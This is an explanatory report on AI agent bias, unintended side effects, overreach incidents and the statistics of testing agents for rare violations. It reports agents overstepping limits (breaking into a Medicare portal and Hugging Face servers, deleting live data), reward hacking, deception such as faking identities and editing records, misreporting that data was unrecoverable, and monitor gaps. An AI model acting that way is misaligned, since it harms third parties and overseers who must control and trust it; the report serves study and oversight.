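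Bias can also enter through the information an agent passes on. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four small or older models write nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and one evaluating the applicant's fit. Changing the applicant's name left the facts largely the same but slightly altered the evaluations, with the larger differences concentrated in a small share of cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name reversed some decisions but did not consistently favour any group. An audit that compared only the groups' success rates would miss these reversals.

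Adding a second agent to a hiring screen can change which candidates advance. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared screening by a single model call with an exchange between an employer's agent and a candidate's agent. They set the pass mark so that both procedures advanced about the same number of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, the single call consistently advanced 43 applications and the two agents 36, but only 24 were the same. The study included no demographic analysis, so it cannot show whether either procedure is biased. But because the two procedures selected different applications, an employer cannot assume that a fairness audit of the old one covers the new one.

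Personal agents may also know a great deal about the person they act for, and this information can bias their decisions. Alexander, Li and Licamele (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday decisions in which models showed significant implicit bias when given personas of different races, gender identities or political views. Because the atlas includes only positive cases, it does not show how common such bias is.

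### Why single decisions pass inspection

Karvonen and Marks print in full one pair of decisions that Claude 4 Sonnet made about a résumé. The résumé described a specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, because the skills would transfer to a private company, but recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, partly because the candidate lacked experience in modern technology companies. Either assessment would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only that one. The model did not mention race or gender in any of its explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the demographic signal.

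Real applicants do not come with a twin, so an operator has to compare groups instead. Suppose an agent approves 50% of applications from one group and 45% from another. By the usual standard, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (its power). The number of cases needed from each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

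The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much approvals vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps require far more cases.

| Approval rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | about 380 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 49% | about 39,200 |

If the airline receives 100 complaints a month from the smaller group, collecting 1,560 takes almost 16 months. Even with unlimited complaints from the other group, it would still need about 780 from the smaller one. After 1,560 cases, a gap of 5 points means that about 78 people were refused who would otherwise have been approved, and the airline cannot tell from its records which 78. A filter that inspected each refusal as it happened could not have identified them either.

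Paired tests need fewer cases because each application is compared with an altered copy of itself. If changing the name flips 10% of decisions, 7.5% in one direction and 2.5% in the other, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same 5-point gap. The airline could run these tests before launch, but they cover only the attributes, prompts and kinds of case the auditor thought to include.

### Mobley v. Workday

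A federal court in California is considering whether job applicants can bring such a claim as a group. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. The tools match and score applications, so they are simpler than an agent, but proving a pattern in an agent's decisions would raise similar problems.

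In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but refused to throw out the whole case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The applicants still allege disparate impact, meaning that the tools disproportionately screen out protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. In June 2026, Lin allowed most of an expanded complaint to proceed. The complaint includes a claim about proxies such as employment gaps, which illness or disability can cause. Her decision was not a final ruling on the merits, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* from the law firm Duane Morris.

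More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group in May 2025. In September 2026 the applicants asked for class status for their claims. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. Lin has not yet decided either request, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

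Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday argues that each employer configures the tools differently and makes its own decisions, and that there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contained no ages. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications. Considering only qualifications would not by itself rule out proxies, since software can treat an unbroken work history as a qualification.

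### Why "be fair" is not one limit

An operator with all the data would still have to decide what to measure, because an agent can satisfy one kind of fairness and fail another. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes an audit that reports three kinds together: whether changing the demographic signal changes the result, whether groups have similar outcomes overall, and whether equally qualified people do equally well.

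Some of these conflicts are mathematical. Suppose the airline's agent flags refund claims as fraudulent. Four quantities describe its performance for a group of customers:

- The base rate, p, is the share of claims that really are fraudulent.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of fraudulent claims that the agent fails to flag.
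- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of honest claims that it flags.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these are tied together:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 claims each, of which 50% are fraudulent in one group and 20% in the other. For both groups, 80% of the claims the agent flags are fraudulent (a PPV of 0.8), and it misses 20% of the fraudulent claims (an FNR of 0.2).

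| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An honest customer in group A is four times as likely to be accused of fraud as one in group B. The airline could reduce group A's false-positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, but the agent would then catch only 100 of that group's 500 fraudulent claims. It could instead let group B's rate rise to 20% while still catching 160 frauds, but then half of the flagged customers in group B would be honest. Better training cannot remove this conflict unless it eliminates all false accusations or the groups' base rates are equal.

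A reasonable reply is that the airline can choose one criterion, rather than satisfy them all, then publish it and have someone audit the agent against it. This turns "be fair" into a testable limit. US employment regulators, for example, have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Approval rates of 45% and 50% would pass, because 45% is 90% of 50%.

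The choice still determines who bears the errors, so it needs a justification that the audit cannot provide. Some criteria are also much harder to audit. Calculating selection rates requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, whereas calculating a false-negative rate in hiring requires knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well, and the employer never finds out. The airline would also have to repeat its audit whenever it changed the model or the prompt, because a single instruction about selectivity brought the gaps back in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

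## How agents cause consequences nobody intended

The airline's agent caused a side effect when it moved a customer's flight and cancelled her connection. A side effect is damage to something the request did not mention, and it can occur even where nobody has set a limit. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond the scope of its task and crosses a limit that someone has set or would obviously expect, for instance by entering a system it has no authority to use. Several mechanisms contribute to both problems.

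### What instructions leave out

A request states a goal but leaves most of its limits unstated. The customer did not ask the agent to keep her connection, her seat next to her child or her vegetarian meal, and she could not have listed everything she wanted left alone. A human clerk would infer most of these limits without thinking. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent optimising for task completion "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

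The airline can add "keep all other flights unchanged" to its standing instructions. This protects the next customer's connection but not her meal. It can also block changes a customer may need, such as a later connection when her first flight moves to the evening. An instruction to ask when in doubt covers more cases, but only those in which the agent recognizes that it is unsure.

### Training that rewards finishing

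Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a forbidden shortcut to the right result scores as well as honest work. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed.

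Impossible tasks strengthen the incentive. Suppose that an honest attempt at such a task always scores 0, while a shortcut earns the full mark of 1 in 5% of attempts. The shortcut's expected score is 0.05, so training favours it over giving up, however rarely it works. The developer could change this in two ways:

- The grader could penalise shortcuts. If it catches half of all attempts and deducts c points each time, the expected score becomes 0.05 − 0.5c, which is below zero once c exceeds 0.1.
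- The grader could pay the agent for stopping. Any payment above 0.05 makes stopping the better choice on the impossible task. But if the agent gets 0.3 for stopping on any task, it will also do better by giving up on solvable tasks where its chance of success is below 30%.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Limiting these rewards to tasks that really are broken avoids rewarding agents for giving up too early, but the grader then needs to be told which tasks are broken, and test designers may not know. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents in one of OpenAI's security tests were unintentionally given tasks that were impossible to solve as specified.

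An operator can create similar pressure by giving a trained agent a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested this with 40 simulated work scenarios, each of which tied the agent's performance to a measurable target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to achieve the result and another that only pressured it through the target. This let the researchers distinguish obedience from violations the agent chose itself.

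Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models tested, had the highest rate. When the researchers later asked models to judge what they had done as agents, the models often recognised it as unethical. The researchers built every scenario around a conflict, so these figures do not estimate how often agents break limits in ordinary work, and newer models may do better. But the range shows that pressure to meet a target affects some models far more than others.

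### Refusals treated as obstacles

A flight booking system might return "flight not found" for one of an agent's requests and "change not permitted on this fare" for another. The model receives both as text. The agent should check the flight number and try again after the first message, but stop or ask someone after the second. Agents are useful largely because they try again after failures, but an agent that treats the fare rule as another failure may cancel the ticket and falsely claim a bereavement fare for the customer.

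OpenAI saw an early example during training on 8 May 2026. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on the internet, but it could not reach them, so the developers had unintentionally set an impossible task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agent reasoned for a long time and then tried, unsuccessfully, to break into the internal service that supplied its software packages. A human assistant would probably have told someone that the links did not work.

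### Permissions wider than the task

To change a customer's flight, an airline's AI agent needs permission to edit one booking for a few minutes. It is easier for the airline to give the agent an account that can edit any booking at any time, but then the agent could misread a booking reference and cancel another customer's trip. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent's authority should match its current task rather than the access it received at deployment.

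In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate sample data for testing on his own computer. By his account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the table of users in his live database. The project's test setting pointed to that database because of a human error, and a person running the same tests could have made the same mistake. But the agent also ran a destructive command without checking what it would delete, and it was able to delete the data because it had access to the live database.

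### Permitted steps that add up

Suppose software caps each goodwill refund an agent can grant at $200. A customer complains about a delayed journey with three flights, and the agent requests $200 for each flight. The software approves all three requests because each is within the cap, so the customer receives $600 for one complaint. Capping the total per customer would prevent this, but someone would have to foresee that the agent might split the refund.

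It is harder to foresee how agents' actions will combine when several agents share a system. OpenAI gave its training agents a common account on the software package service so they could install what they needed. In May 2026 the agents began using it to leave notes for one another, which their ordinary permissions allowed. One agent asked for a missing file, others found the request, and the service gradually became a message board that nobody had planned.

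### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent's mistake does more harm when nobody can reverse it, and whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances. An airline can restore a cancelled seat until another passenger takes it, and a deleted file can be recovered if someone made a backup. The agent may not know these circumstances when it acts.

Cragg recommends human approval for deletions, payments, access changes and messages to outsiders. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent reviewing work on Matt Shumer's computer misread the location of a folder and began deleting his home directory. He stopped it after it had deleted a substantial amount. Requiring approval would have given him a chance to object first. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. Approval is less useful for actions that look harmless. The airline's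 supervisor might well approve "change flight to 7:15" without noticing that this also cancels the connection.

### Three everyday failures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should not change anything. The agent still ran commands that deleted live data, according to the AI Incident Database. Lemkin said it also told him that the data could not be restored, which proved false. The instruction was clear, so ignoring it was the model's error. But Replit had also given an agent doing development work access to the live database, and the company later began separating development work from live data.

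Earlier that year Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him first. Fowler had requested a search, and he had reason to expect a question before any payment because OpenAI had trained Operator to request confirmation before purchases. The fault lay with the model and with a safeguard that depended on the model to request confirmation.

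Responsibility is less clear in the case of Muse, Meta's agent. In September 2026 it accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Mint reports that Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but had thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

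Muse acted within the permission as the software recorded it. The interface let Robb approve future offers with one click, before he knew the price or the buyer, and he misunderstood what he was approving. A more cautious agent might still have asked before giving a stranger an address. Retraining the model to obey instructions more closely would not have helped much, since Muse was already following the instruction "Always". Robb could have rejected a disappointing offer had he seen it, but he could not take back his address once the buyer had it.

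### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI used an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament by the Australian government in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused it access to certain information, the agent found a way in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes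 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Nobody had told the agent to enter non-public systems, and the refusals were a limit on its access.

The known harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". He said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

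The warning took 83 days to reach the Australian government. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. If the agent had altered the statistics instead of reading them, researchers could have used the wrong figures for almost three months.

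### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewers that restrict its public products. It also wasn't running its monitors for the models' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they overcame both restrictions.

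OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the incident at OpenAI's offices, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion largely to agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct flag but expected the scorer to reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack caused real damage but could not have improved the agents' scores.

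Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One paused after reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority over the task. Other agents refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Stating the limit more clearly might have helped, but the agents that paused and then continued had already recognised it.

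The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that they accessed accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but earlier agent activity had disabled its software package service.

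People had chances to stop the agents sooner. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its ordinary safeguards, ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, could have reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

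Both findings come from the company's own tests, and the company had improved its monitor using lessons from the investigation. A hundredfold reduction would still leave some risk when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If the reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and it took only one agent to start the main message board.

The intrusion also delayed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 26 August.

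### AISI's security tests

Later that month, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acted against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents attempted security challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It did not instruct the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such instructions.

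AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. They were distributed as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages, some with harmful files attached. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects and that several outcomes depended on human vigilance.

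In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. This fits the incentive described above, but some agents overreached even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The maintainer would have received the same messages either way, but an agent that thought he was part of the simulation made a different error from one that knew he was real.

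Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this figure is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere. The filters were off, and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so one overreaching run could make others more likely.

### Why incident counts give no rate

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, a count that Mint dates to May 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each incident for overreach and for deception, meaning steps the agent took to hide what it had done. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

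The catalogue does not show how often agents behave this way. The number of incidents that become public is

incidents reported = runs × violation rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose agents carried out 440,000 runs. If 1 run in 10,000 involved a violation, and people noticed and reported every one, there would be 44 reports. There would also be 44 if 1 run in 100 involved a violation but people noticed and reported only 1% of them. The same count is therefore compatible with violation rates that differ by a factor of 100, and nobody knows the actual number of runs either.

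METR's 44 incidents don't show how often agents overreach, partly because of how METR collected them. It took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. A company that publishes more incidents will appear more often in the list, so the counts can't be used to compare how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents overreach.

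METR also notes that none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in their logs, and infers that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging for these 44 cases, but an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

Companies also differ in what they treat as an incident. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it in September. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had classified the behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one.

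Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for real-world incidents of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that people had not given them. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that they found 698 incidents among more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, with a 4.9-fold rise over the period. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often such incidents happen overall, because people are more likely to post a conversation when something strange happens in it. The rise could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents or more people posting about them.

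AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is a true rate because the institute reviewed all 122 runs. It applies to seven models attempting difficult security challenges with open internet access and filters turned off.

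## Why a good average does not show that an agent is under control

Most tests of agents measure how often they complete a task, not how often they break a limit. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the mean rate of task success as the dominant measure. If an agent attempts T test tasks and scores s₁ on the first, s₂ on the next and so on, its average quality is

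(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) ÷ T

A claim of control has a different form. Someone must first write down the allowed set, meaning the outputs that the operator permits in response to each input. The strictest claim is then

for every permitted input, every output the agent can produce is in the allowed set

One counterexample refutes this claim. No list of successful tests can prove it, because customers can phrase their requests in an unlimited number of ways. A weaker claim tolerates violations with a small probability, ε:

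for every permitted input, the output is in the allowed set with probability at least 1 − ε

An operator can weaken this further by applying the probability to the overall mix of requests instead of to each one. Like the guarantee from conformal factuality, this version does not protect any particular kind of request.

An agent can score well and still break the limits set for it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. A test that checked only the booking would give the agent full marks.

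A violation rate is the average of a score that is 1 when the agent breaks a limit and 0 when it does not. An average can therefore support a claim of control if the testers score violations, choose inputs that resemble real use and run enough trials. Claims about control and claims about typical performance differ most in the number of trials they need. A test of 400 tasks can establish an 80% success rate to within about 4 percentage points. If the same 400 runs contain no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 violations in a million runs.

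Writing down the allowed set is often harder than running the tests. For example, a set that only caps each refund still allows the split refunds described earlier. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues consider the definition and the conditions unsettled for today's agents. An agent may reach a correct result by unsafe steps, and it may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. The calculations below assume that both the definition and the conditions are settled.

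### How small chances accumulate

If an agent has a probability p of breaking a limit at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% chance per step and 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Chance of a violation per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

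To keep the chance of any violation over 50 steps below 1%, the agent could violate the limit on at most about 1 step in 5,000.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step and that the steps are independent. Real agents probably satisfy neither assumption. An agent that wrongly believes a supervisor has lifted the refund cap will exceed it repeatedly in the same run. If 1 run in 100 went wrong at every step and the others never did, only 1% of runs would contain a violation. If no run contained more than one violation, 50% of runs would contain one. The rate per step is 1% in both cases, so we cannot tell from that rate alone how many customers the agent will affect.

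The formula also fits violations better than ordinary mistakes, because many violations cannot be corrected at the next step. An agent that looks up the wrong flight can notice the mistake, look up the right one and still complete the task.

Longer chains of delegation can raise both the average score and the violation rate. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents delegate to other agents. In some of these hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain grew longer, even where they completed more of their tasks.

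Small chances also accumulate across runs. An agent that breaks a limit once in 100,000 runs will do so about once every 100 days if it handles 1,000 runs a day, and 10 times a day if it handles a million. These averages hold even if the violations are not independent, but violations that share a cause can cluster. At a million runs a day, the airline might see 10 violations every day, or 3,650 on the day a supplier changes the format of its fare data and none for the rest of the year. A complaints team could handle 10 a day much more easily.

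### How many clean runs a guarantee needs

Suppose an agent's true violation rate is p. The chance that it completes n independent test runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below p need this chance to be 5% or less, because then an agent as bad as p would rarely have passed. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 runs without a violation, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one violation turns up during the test, the testers need about 474,000 runs in total to rule out 1 in 100,000.

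Computers can do 300,000 runs in parallel, so the running time need not be a great obstacle, but checking the results may be. A person who spent five minutes checking each run would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years.

An automatic checker is faster but misses some violations. If a checker of refund decisions matched the 87% achieved by Yang and colleagues' best checker, and missed the rest at random, the testers would need about 344,000 clean runs instead of 300,000. But more runs will not reveal a kind of violation that the checker always misses, such as a discount offered in a language it handles poorly.

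The test runs must also resemble real use. Repeating 300 scripted conversations 1,000 times each produces 300,000 runs that provide strong evidence about those conversations but little about any others. Attackers make this problem worse because they do not choose inputs at random. If one input in a million makes the agent break a limit, there is a 74% chance that 300,000 random tests will miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

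Finally, changing the agent can make the test results out of date, as can happen with a bias audit. Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever the change affects, so an airline that rewords its agent's instructions each month could spend much of its time retesting.

### What happened with life-critical software

The same arithmetic applies to the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that meets NASA's target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years for one failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a precise estimate.

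Butler and Finelli examined ways around this. One was to keep finding and repairing bugs, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. They fitted such lines to data from six programs. For one, the line reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together in only about three of every trillion executions. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the failures were independent.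 Showing that failures are independent at the required level would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

Developers often add a second model to check an AI agent. Suppose the airline's agent breaks a limit in 1 run in 1,000 and the checker misses 1% of violations in a separate test. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 undetected violation in 100,000 runs. But if the checker shares the agent's misunderstandings, it might miss half of the agent's actual violations, making the rate 1 in 2,000. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying error rates this way for agents built on the same model.

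Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing, extrapolation from repairs, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence would let engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but not as high as some designers were demanding. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours.

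These results concern extremely low failure rates, so they do not show that testing software is futile. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs and runs quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to their one-in-a-billion target takes only about 1.3 years. They add that deciding whether each answer is correct usually takes longer than producing it.

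An airline that wants fewer than one violation in 100,000 runs needs far less reliability than an aircraft designer does, so it can feasibly do enough test runs. It will have more trouble obtaining representative inputs and a checker that recognises every violation. The 1993 calculations did not account for either difficulty.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Testers could need fewer runs if they learned more from each one. A run that ends without a violation might have come close to one, but a pass-or-fail test does not record how close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict behaviour that has not yet appeared. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

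They give the model the same query many times, or calculate the relevant probabilities directly, to estimate how likely that query is to produce a given bad output. They call this its elicitation probability. Two queries that both produced refusals in a single test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in 200. The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, q, of each query in a sample of, say, 1,000.
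2. Convert each q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for maximums such as the highest flood in a century. Many distributions are similar in their largest values.

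In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 1%. The quantity −log q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. On a straight line it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
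|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no alarming outputs. But among the next 100,000 queries, the developer could expect to find one that produces such an output in about one of every eight attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead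 of the extremes.

They also tested whether developer instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose options that gained it power, kept it running or moved its data elsewhere. In these tests, the forecast probabilities were off by only 5 percentage points on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does over 50 steps with real tools.

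Forecasting improves on counting failures because it can warn of a violation before one occurs, but it does not provide a guarantee. With an error of up to a factor of 10 in either direction, a forecast of 10 violations a day could mean anything from 1 to 100. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model's refusals. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample.

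A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), tries to measure such probabilities more directly. It adapts a technique from physics that reaches a very rare event through a series of less rare ones, and suggests that its estimates could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. More precise estimates would help with the factor of 10 but not with a change in what users ask.

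### Two agents that both average 80%

An average also does not show how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of an airline's test tasks on average. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

Outcome consistency, one of Rabanser and colleagues' measures, distinguishes them. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is

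(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over tasks. A second measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. It comes from τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

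| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
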